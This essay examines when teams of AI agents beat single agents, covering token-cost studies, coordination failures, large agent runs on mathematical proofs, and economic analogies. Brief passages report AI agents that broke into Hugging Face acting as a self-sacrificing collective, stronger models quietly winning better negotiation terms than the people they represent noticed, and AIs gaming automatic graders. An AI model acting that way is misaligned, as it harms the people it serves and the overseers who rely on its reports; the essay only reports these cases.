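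NextGen Operator's *When one agent beats your multi-agent system* (2026) reports that Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford compared a single agent with teams of agents in April 2026, giving the single agent the same computing budget as an entire team. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents* describes tests with four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller open models) on two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning. The tests compared the single agent with five team designs, including chains of agents, debates and groups whose answers were combined. The single agent was almost always the best option or as good as the best, and it used considerably fewer resources.

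One reason to expect this is that dividing a problem can't add information if one agent already has all of it. A message can contain only what the sender has in its context or can work out from it, and usually contains less. The other agents also use part of their budget to read the message.

The argument assumes that the single agent can use everything in its context, but real models often can't. As the context gets longer, they get worse at picking out what matters, a problem called "context rot". They may also overlook information in the middle of a long text. A team can then do better because each member has less to read.

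Kim and colleagues also tried to give teams and single agents equal budgets, but their results suggest they equalised only part of the computation. Teams whose members communicated had about the same average success rate as single agents but only a fifth to about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. They must therefore have used about three to five times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes their losses in Minecraft even more striking.

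*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that, with equal computing power, two kinds of team beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points. In self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times separately and the most common answer wins. Agents that read each other's work can therefore do slightly better than agents that only vote. This finding is compatible with the Stanford result because it doesn't show that teams would beat one agent that spent the whole budget on a longer line of reasoning.

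### When a team uses fewer tokens

On some jobs a team can even be cheaper than a single agent, because of how models read. An agent that works in many steps usually has to process its whole earlier record again at each step. Suppose it reads 1,000 documents of 2,400 tokens, one per step, and keeps them all in its context. It processes 2,400 tokens at the first step, 4,800 at the second and 2.4 million at the last. The total is

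2,400 × (1,000 × 1,001 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.2 billion tokens

If 100 agents each read ten of the documents instead, the total falls to 100 × 2,400 × (10 × 11 ÷ 2), or 13.2 million. Dividing the reading among *n* agents cuts the total by a factor of roughly *n*, as long as no agent needs to read everything.

Doubleword, a company that sells access to AI models, describes one comparison in *Agent swarm*. A team of Kimi K2.6 agents worked through a collection of files using 5.6 million tokens, at a cost of about $6.70. Doubleword projected that a single Claude Opus agent would need about 300 million tokens and cost about $300, even with a discount for text it had already processed. The single agent had used 27.7 million tokens about 7 per cent of the way through, and 95 per cent of those came from rereading its own record.

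This was not a controlled test. The two sides used different models, the company profits when customers run many agents, and nobody finished the single-agent run. A better-designed single agent could also have written notes and discarded the files as it went. But the calculation shows why results can depend on whether researchers count only the tokens agents write or also those they read.

Adding agents eventually increases the number of tokens each agent uses, too. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents that were building applications. Tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose because the agents needed more tokens to coordinate. Total token use kept rising with team size. A team of about eight therefore used the fewest tokens per agent, but it would not necessarily build the best application or cost the least.

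### Paying for speed

A team that uses more tokens than a single agent may still be worthwhile if it finishes sooner. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about the future of AI, measured this tradeoff in *Swarm Scaling* (September 2026). He found that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could in theory finish in about half the time.

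This gives a value for λ, the parallelisation exponent. Suppose a single agent needs *T* tokens to reach some level of performance, and a team of *n* matches one agent that has *n*^λ times the tokens of each member. Each member then needs *T*/*n*^λ tokens, so the team finishes *n*^λ times as fast as the single agent but uses *n*^(1−λ) times as many tokens in total. If four agents take half the time of one, 4^λ = 2, so λ is 0.5. Ord's estimates ranged from 0.48 to 0.68, and Imas and colleagues use these exponents for AI teams in their theory of the firm.

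| Agents | Speed-up at λ = 0.48 | Total tokens at λ = 0.48 | Speed-up at λ = 0.68 | Total tokens at λ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 3.0 times | 3.3 times | 4.8 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 | 9 times | 11 times | 23 times | 4.4 times |
| 10,000 | 83 times | 120 times | 525 times | 19 times |

The bottom rows use the same λ for much larger teams, though λ may change with team size. They also leave out any time agents spend waiting for each other.

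Imas and colleagues summarise Ord's result by saying that extra agents return about half the gain of longer reasoning, which is true when both are measured in doublings. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of agents twice is worth the same as doubling one agent's thinking time once. The difference grows with team size, and 100 times as many agents would be worth only ten times as much thinking.

Clark reports that Ord had hoped for a lower λ, because that would make a runaway acceleration of AI research less likely. Ord's range is above the 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for tests of the chess program Stockfish, and just below the 0.7 that Greenblatt and Lifland assumed for growing AI companies. The comparison is only rough, because Ord measured how well AI teams do on particular tasks, while the other figures describe the progress of a program or a field over years, when researchers also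 have to decide which tasks are worth doing.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) identified 14 ways in which teams of language models go wrong. These fall into three groups: agents have poor instructions about the task or their role, they misunderstand or work against each other, or they fail to check the result properly. Imas and colleagues cite the study for failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent across workflows.

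Those rates do not show how many of the failures came from working in a team, because agents also fail when working alone. In the Google experiment, single agents failed on 37 to 68 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. The list of failures is more useful, because it shows designers where to look for problems in a team.

*Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic that isolated one of these failures, the failure to share what only some members know. Four agents had to make a decision together. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, while the facts that pointed to the right one were known to only one or a few of them. To succeed, the agents who knew these facts had to insist on them, and the others had to believe them despite the apparent consensus.

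After discussion, teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time, so the models could do the reasoning, but the teams failed to pool the facts. Psychologists call this the *hidden-profile problem*, and human groups have it too. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and Azhar and Warren say that nobody knows why they did so much better.

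They had found something similar with new ideas. When they blended several models' answers, the result kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that just one model had proposed. A team that looks for agreement will tend to discard what only one member has noticed, which in research may be the most valuable thing the team has.

### Can agents learn to cooperate?

In most of these experiments, people wrote each agent's role into its instructions and chose which agents could talk to each other. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Research similarly specified separate agents for searching and for citations, and how many agents to create. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that such instructions were temporary. It compared them to the phrase "let's think step by step", which people used to add to their requests until companies trained models to reason at length without it.

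The same could happen with teamwork. A company could give a group of agents a task, let them decide how to divide it, and train the model on whatever works. The model might learn how many copies to create, which parts of a job need shared information and how to settle conflicts. It might also learn when not to use a team, such as when answering a simple question.

Epoch AI thought the rewards would be large enough to justify the effort, since Claude Research's use of parallel tools had cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. It admitted that some customers would rather pay less for a worse answer, and that teams offer large gains only on tasks whose parts need little shared context. Epoch AI believed most economically important tasks are like this, but called the exact share an open problem.

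Epoch AI expected that within a year or two companies would announce models trained to coordinate. Doubleword traces its own method to a February 2026 report by the Chinese company Moonshot, which described an orchestrator trained to create specialised agents and run them in parallel. Ethan Mollick, who teaches and researches management, had expected that organising agents would take careful human design, like building a company. By October 2026 he had decided he was wrong, because models could learn to do this too (Mollick 2026, *The Dot and the Swarm*). His essay describes experience with recent products and does not compare teams with single agents on equal budgets.

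Training agents to cooperate is difficult in a way that training a single agent isn't, because writing a helpful message helps only if other agents use it, and reading messages helps only if they are useful. Suppose two agents succeed 50 per cent of the time working separately, and would succeed 80 per cent of the time if both communicated well. If one writes careful messages and the other ignores them, they succeed 45 per cent of the time, because the writer has wasted part of its budget. The result is the same if one agent spends its budget reading useless messages. Training rewards whatever does slightly better than before, so from 50 per cent it would push both agents away from communicating, even though 80 per cent is possible.

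OpenAI seems to have met this problem in practice. Imas and colleagues cite Noam Brown, a researcher there, who observed that when companies train several agents together, the agents readily settle into working independently. He attributes less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs at the frontier to coordination between agents, and the rest to single agents that can work competently for a long time. This is one researcher's judgement, but OpenAI has a strong reason to notice if teamwork mattered more.

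Companies could try to avoid the trap by first training agents on human examples of good teamwork, or on tasks that no agent can finish without the others' information. Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment is close to such a task, since most of the agents start without the facts they need.

### Which failures are likely to last?

Poor organisation can make a team of agents look incapable of work it could otherwise do. The software company Cursor had two versions of its agent team rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in a different programming language, working only from its documentation. The old version got stuck in conflicts between the changes its agents had made. Every configuration of the new version, which separated planners from workers, passed the entire test suite, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

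SQLite is a favourable case, because it has detailed documentation and extensive tests, and models have probably seen its published code in training. Cursor was also testing its own product. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin), Cursor admits that its earlier team's most ambitious project, a web browser, worked as a demonstration but was far from polished. Still, having many agents clearly did not make the old version's conflicts inevitable.

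Cursor's result also suggests that strong models should plan while cheaper ones do most of the work. Kim and colleagues found nearly the opposite for web research, where strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This may be because a good plan can turn much of a programming job into small tasks with clear instructions, while an agent searching the web has to judge each page as it finds it. Neither result is a general rule about which role should go to the best model.

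Failures to pool information also look at least partly temporary, since teams of Mythos 5 agents made the right decision far more often than the same kind of team using other models. The Mythos 5 teams were right 85 per cent of the time, while the single agent was right almost every time, and this gap may shrink further.

The steps in the Minecraft task must be done in order, which explains why a team would do no better than a single agent, but not why it would do 39 to 70 per cent worse. A good orchestrator would have recognised that the job couldn't be divided and given all of it to one agent, with almost no loss. Better models should therefore avoid most of the drop in performance, but they still couldn't make a team outperform a single agent on this task.

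It is harder to judge how much time and information teams of better models will lose when agents pass on what they know. Messages will always take time to write and read, and short ones will leave something out. Better models may choose more wisely what to include. They may also get better at using very long contexts, which would help single agents more than teams, because single agents now do worst when contexts are long. So a team of better models could do more than today's teams and still have a smaller advantage over one agent with the same budget.

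## Can the work of thousands of agents be combined into one result?

In most of the controlled tests, a team of agents had to produce one short answer. A large project produces thousands of pieces, and somebody has to integrate them, which means joining them into a result that is correct as a whole. This *integration* can be hard even when the job is easy to divide. If twenty translators each take one chapter of a novel, every chapter may read well, but the book can still be wrong because three of them gave the same character different names, or because the first translator dropped a hint that the last chapter depends on.

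### Parts that barely affect each other

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped found AI, described the kind of work that is easy to integrate. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each and whose telephones keep ringing. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds groups of ten parts that hold together on their own, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. When he answers the phone, only the group he is working on falls apart.

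Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times, since Tempus needs 2.3 million steps on average and Hora about 1,200.

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the parts inside each group affect each other strongly but the groups affect each other only weakly. In the short run, each group behaves almost as if the others did not exist. Agents working on such a system need to know very little about each other's work. But weak effects can add up when there are thousands of groups, and an agent that works on only one group may have no way to notice the total.

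### The burden of knowledge

Another difficulty in human projects is that the people who understand one part often can't understand the next. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from the one who devised the idea production function, explained why in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge grows, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, so people study for longer and learn narrower fields. Jones found that American inventors had become older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in larger teams. Specialists then have to combine their work with that of people whose fields they never learned.

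The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is an extreme case. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Huxiu, nobody had ever read all of it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was finished, but it had a gap that took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages to fill. In *Big mathematics*, a history of the project, Remmert and Waldecker highlight how much it depended on trust and consensus.

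A language model seems to escape this burden because every copy has learned something about every field. Kevin Buzzard leads a human project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check. Copies of one model, Anthropic's Claude, wrote an entire proof of this kind first. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports Buzzard's observation that the proof covered algebra, harmonic analysis, geometry and number theory.

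A model's training doesn't include what its copies discover during a project. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. Even at ten tokens a line, an agent would have to read 130 million tokens to know all of it. In Claude's early attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

A limited context therefore brings back the burden of knowledge in a milder form. An agent doesn't need years of study to enter a field, but it can hold only part of the project in its context at a time. It can switch specialities much faster than a person can, as long as somebody has written down the information it needs.

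### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official version has four statements, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the flow always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.

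On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In the solution, a fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches. As it shrinks, it spins faster, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time while the total energy stays finite. The difficulty was making the fluid's own motion cause this. The terms for acceleration, pressure, momentum and viscosity all had to become enormous but cancel precisely enough to keep the outside force smooth.

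OpenAI's staff began the run on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems. They gave all the open Millennium Problems and a few easier ones to agents running on a new internal model. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

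One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to it and gave them the Euler solution. Assuming the Euler agents started at the same time as the rest, fewer than 40 of the 88 hours remained.

The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful findings and pass them to other groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance and ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

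During the Navier–Stokes work, the 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages. On average, each agent sent about 270, or one every 20 minutes, and wrote about 48,000 tokens between messages. Unless the messages were very long, the agents spent most of their tokens thinking alone. Ten thousand agents form nearly 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, at most about 5 per cent of the pairs communicated directly.

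Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. This direction seems to have mattered, because people chose the target, moved agents between problems and decided when groups of agents should share information. These people acted much like Kitcher's philosopher-monarch, who sends scientists wherever they are most useful.

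It is also unclear how much the result depended on combining the agents' work, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of agents whose work ended up in the proof. The proof may have combined ideas from hundreds of agents, which would be a remarkable achievement, or one agent may have had the decisive idea and a few others completed it, which would make the run mainly a very large search.

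### How much did teamwork contribute?

Noam Brown estimates that coordination between agents accounts for less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs, which suggests that they are mostly due to the underlying model. The Euler result fits his view, since a hundredth as many agents solved a problem that OpenAI had not expected them to solve.

However, we can't infer from a share of the credit what would have happened without the team. Ord's experiments with small teams imply that 10,000 agents work 83 to 525 times as fast as one. At those rates, a single agent would have needed between ten months and five years to match the 88-hour run. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the teams Ord tested, and it assumes that one agent could keep making progress for that long. But it shows how the model could deserve most of the credit even if using 10,000 agents cut the time to an answer from months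 or years to days.

OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem at that speed in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This is consistent with Willison's estimate of $6.5 million at public prices.

Some of the credit may also belong to people outside OpenAI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had already solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Rumours about their work led OpenAI to start its run. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it became public, and that the two Euler proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the forced version first.

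OpenAI also says it thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, the agents started with more help than their prompts contained. Even without that data, the rumour was useful because it gave OpenAI reason to think that problems like these were now within reach.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

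Anthropic's Fermat project is a clearer case of integration, because every piece of the result is on record. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising it requires spelling out every step in Lean, including the steps that human readers fill in and the older results that Wiles relied on. Buzzard's project is funded until 2029 and currently assumes some of those older results.

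Dozens of Claude agents finished a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026, supervised by Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng. They used about six billion output tokens, a twentieth of what the Navier–Stokes agents used. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other mathematics.

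According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the early attempts failed because the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. The project succeeded after Peng's team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had built. About 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding automatically generated code, came from the failed attempts.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof. Nobody can edit a statement after publishing it. An agent trying to prove a hard theorem can import other statements and treat them as true, even if they have no proof yet. The computer then checks that the hard theorem follows from them, and each unproved statement becomes a separate task that any agent can take on. When all these tasks are complete, the platform automatically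 marks the hard theorem as proved.

An agent can work on the later steps of the proof while others are still working on the earlier ones, because the statement connecting the two parts is fixed and exact. This changes the project's critical path. In ordinary mathematics, people also sometimes assume a result and prove it later, but the risk of a misunderstanding grows with each assumption.

ScienceNet's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026) reports that agents at Tsinghua University formalised part of the classification of finite simple groups. One theorem required 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain of dependent statements had 458 levels. A team that finished each level before starting the next could therefore work on only 66 statements at a time, on average. The Tsinghua system ran independent tasks in parallel but made changes one at a time if they might affect the whole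 project. This made it 4.2 times as fast as working without parallel tasks.

Starting from unproved statements is risky because one may be false, so the Claude agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a lemma after arguing through a case it should have calculated. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had relied on the lemma. Two days earlier, the agents had discovered another false statement at about ten in the morning, and by one o'clock had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it.

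The agents proved the last open statement at 10 pm on the eleventh day. Within the same minute, they finished two of the deepest parts of the proof and the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Fifteen thousand pages in 24 days

Axiom Math's project was larger and needed more people. Over 24 days, the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that formalised the whole classification of finite simple groups in 43.1 million lines of Lean. Huxiu reports that the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. The agents' initial plan drew on 139 papers and books, but the number is now 715, according to the project's website.

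The agents were combining papers that different people had written over several decades, and some of the papers contained mistakes. Most were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A 1986 proof by John Walter depended on a claim that is false for one group.

The agents could not fix the error by changing one line, because other parts of the classification relied on Walter's theorem. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on the repair, which required a new theorem based on a theory Solomon had published in 1976. The classification survived, but a community that worked largely on trust had left the faulty argument unrepaired in the literature for 40 years.

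OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 needed no integration, because a proof about one problem didn't have to fit with a proof about another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. When OpenAI found a sign error the next day, it withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported, and left the other 719 in place.

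| Result | Effort | What had to fit together | What one error could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 agents, 88 hours | The steps of one new argument | The whole proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of agents, 11 days | 29,511 theorems | Every theorem that depended on the error |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens of agents, 24 days | Results from hundreds of papers and books | Every result that depended on the error |
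| 722 manuscripts | About 4,000 problems, mostly one prompt each | Nothing | The manuscripts that contained it |

The manuscripts are evidence of how much work many instances can do, but not of whether those instances could complete one large project together.

### Why a proof checker makes joining cheap

Suppose each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and nobody checked them. About 30 would be wrong, and the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a trillion. A human editor would have to find those 30 errors. Lean rejects a faulty proof as soon as an agent submits it, so the agent can fix it before anyone builds on it.

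Lean also lets an agent use a colleague's proof without reading it or trusting the colleague. The agent needs only the statement that was proved, which might be a few lines long even if the proof has thousands. In Simon's terms, a formal proof is almost perfectly decomposable once people or agents have written the right statements.

Prove2Me had checked each proof only against the statements it imported, so Anthropic's team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform and then built the entire tree as a single project. The build would have failed if any part had rested on an unproved assumption. Other software confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and a second checker, nanoda, which has its own version of Lean's core, accepted every part.

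The second checker was a sensible precaution. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let it accept a fake proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since written a fix.

No proof checker can verify that a statement means what its author intended. An agent might leave out a condition or write something that is true for trivial reasons, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of the proved statements faithfully expressed the original mathematics. On their platform, people check the main goal, its definitions and the most important intermediate results. To help them, an agent that hasn't seen the source translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation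 with the original.

This is manageable for a project like Fermat's Last Theorem, because a mistaken intermediate statement can't make the final theorem false. At worst, the statement is useless and an agent has to replace it. A textbook has hundreds of results that matter in their own right, so people have far more to check.

### What isolation costs

Prove2Me's pieces fit together easily because each agent worked in isolation, but this also made the result bulky. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the finished Fermat proof, Claude found that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated a statement in another file word for word. About a fifth of all the lines were copies, and more than 300 files contained the same basic lemma.

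The result was also hard to maintain. Updating the proof for a newer version of Lean meant changing 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. In a library written by people, a common lemma would be stated once for everyone to use. That saves space, but changing the lemma could then break hundreds of other proofs.

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) instead had agents share one set of files. They used 30,000 short-lived agents to formalise a 500-page mathematics textbook in a week, for about $100,000. Some agents wrote the statements, others proved them, and two kinds of reviewer checked the mathematics and the code. Every accepted change then had to join a single queue.

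The queue became a bottleneck. A change often waited so long that the shared files no longer matched the versions it was written for. The agent then had to fix the change and send it to the back of the queue. About 3,300 agents got a change through, or roughly one every three minutes for the whole week. Launching more agents would not have sped up the queue. Lean could verify that each change was correct, but the project's organisation still limited how quickly agents could combine their changes.

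On Prove2Me, six agents later formalised another textbook in 13 days, producing slightly more code for about $400 in subscriptions. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because the six agents used newer models, the books differed, and subscriptions are priced differently from metered use. The result still suggests that much of the earlier effort went into problems that better organisation or better models could avoid.

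### Joining work without a complete check

Software also consists of parts that depend on each other, but programmers usually check it with tests, which cover only some possible situations. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic documented the difficulties in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into processor instructions. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines.

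At first the work divided well. The agents had hundreds of small tests, so each could choose a different failing test and fix the cause. Then they tried to compile Linux, a very large operating system, as a single task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler he knew to be reliable. He had GCC compile most of Linux and the agents' compiler handle only a random selection of files. If the result didn't work, the fault was in those files, so different agents could look for different bugs. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another method to find them. Towards the end of the project, new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked.

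These failures differ from those in the Fermat project. A theorem's statement contains everything that other proofs need from it, but software can do exactly what its description promises and still cause trouble by using too much memory, running too slowly or changing data that another part relies on. Programmers can write down some requirements for such behavior and even prove that a program meets them, but few large projects have descriptions that complete. Cursor's experience fits this pattern. Its agents succeeded with SQLite, which has detailed documentation and tests, while the web browser built by an earlier team remained unpolished.

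Better agents will write better tests and notice more conflicts, so the failures of early 2026 may not last. But Carlini could use GCC as a reference only because people had already spent decades building a compiler. Gloeckle and colleagues mention criticism that the agents' compiler still relied on GCC for part of the Linux boot process. A team designing a new product has no finished version to compare its work with. Someone has to decide what counts as correct, and if that person forgets a requirement, every test may pass even though the parts don't work together.

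## Would a large population of AIs act on the world like an economy?

An economy doesn't have to combine everyone's work into one correct result. A bakery and a shipyard can both do well without sharing a design, and their customers decide which products are worth making. A large population of AIs that worked like an economy would therefore avoid some of the integration problems of a large project. But it would also need machines, materials, laws and customers, which copying a model doesn't supply.

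### A country of geniuses

The best-known version of the comparison is Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for weeks on any task a person could do through a computer. It has no body, but it can direct robots, laboratory equipment and people. Millions of copies run at once, either pursuing unrelated tasks or collaborating as people would.

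Amodei doesn't think such a country would transform the world in days. He lists five things that would hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a much better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
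- People set limits through laws, habits and institutions, such as the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can change.

Adding geniuses to a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow achieves little, like adding pilots to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei expects these limits to constrain the AIs heavily at first and less over time as they find ways around them, for example by replacing animal experiments with faster ones on cells.

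He is hopeful about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, and often the same people make several. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could be used to edit genes in general. He takes both facts as signs that talent is scarcer than experiments. He guesses that the country could make 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one.

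He was less confident about economic growth, which depends more on people and institutions. He also doubted that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem" of planning an economy without markets.

His timetable has slipped only a little. In 2024 he thought the country could arrive as early as 2026. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called it likely if AI kept improving in the same way for another year or two. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He still expected great economic benefits, but he asked companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The arrival date depends partly on the fourth item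 in his list, the limits that people set.

### What "country" adds to "firm"

A firm usually has one set of owners and one set of accounts. It buys what it can't make, and it relies on courts, roads and a currency that others provide. A country contains many people and firms that have different aims and trade with each other. It also has institutions that enforce contracts and settle disputes, and physical capital such as factories, power stations and ports.

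Amodei's datacentre supplies mainly skilled labour. The AI copies in it could design a vaccine but would need other people's factories to make it and clinics to give it to patients. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that getting the COVID vaccines to everyone took a year and a half.

It is also unclear whether the copies would have many aims or one. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the analogy to a country of geniuses "is not perfect", because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something alien. He described the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, which is not how most countries behave.

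Copies that work for different customers have different aims and may have to bargain. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said in September 2026 that stronger models systematically got better terms when they negotiated with weaker ones, and that the people the models represented did not notice, as 赵 reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. A market between AIs could therefore run smoothly and still favour whoever can afford the best model. Consumer law and other human institutions address some problems of this kind, but they rely on cheated customers eventually noticing.

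### What prices do

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could replace a market, because much of the knowledge an economy uses concerns particular times and places. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle. By the time a planner had collected these facts, many would be out of date.

Hayek's main example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a valuable new use for the metal. The price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to something else. Hardly any of them know why tin has become scarce, and they don't need to.

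Part of this argument is weaker for AIs, because an agent can hand over its complete record. But a planner would still have to read the records, as in a large firm of copies. If a million agents each wrote a 1,000-token report every hour, the planner would have to read a billion tokens an hour to decide which agents should get more computing power. If computing power has a price, each agent can instead compare that one number with the value of its own next experiment.

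Shared records also don't show identical agents how to act differently from one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with the same record each had to choose a resource, and a group could complete eight jobs if its members chose well. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. When the experimenters gave each agent a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Almost the same share of agents asked for the most popular resource in both cases, so the different numbers probably helped by making members of the same group choose differently. Agents using another model, Haiku, all chose the same resource whatever number they had.

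A price could serve the same purpose as the numbers, since it rises when too many agents want the same thing. But it affects only agents that have something to lose by paying it. Copies that care only about their task would need budgets, and whoever set those budgets would be doing some of the planning that the market was supposed to replace.

Records also lack the knowledge that nobody has yet. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) applies Hayek's argument to AIs improving themselves in an isolated datacentre. Customers often discover what they want only when somebody offers it at a price, so the AIs could not work out what customers want in advance by simulating them. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software bugs. An isolated AI that trained against such graders could keep raising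 its score without becoming more useful.

Reed's argument is strong for selling products or running a company, but weak for mathematics, where a proof checker can run inside the datacentre. OpenAI's agents, for example, solved Navier–Stokes without customers. The argument also doesn't require every AI to trade, since it would be enough for some to work in the outside world and send back what they learned.

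### One agent for everyone, or one each?

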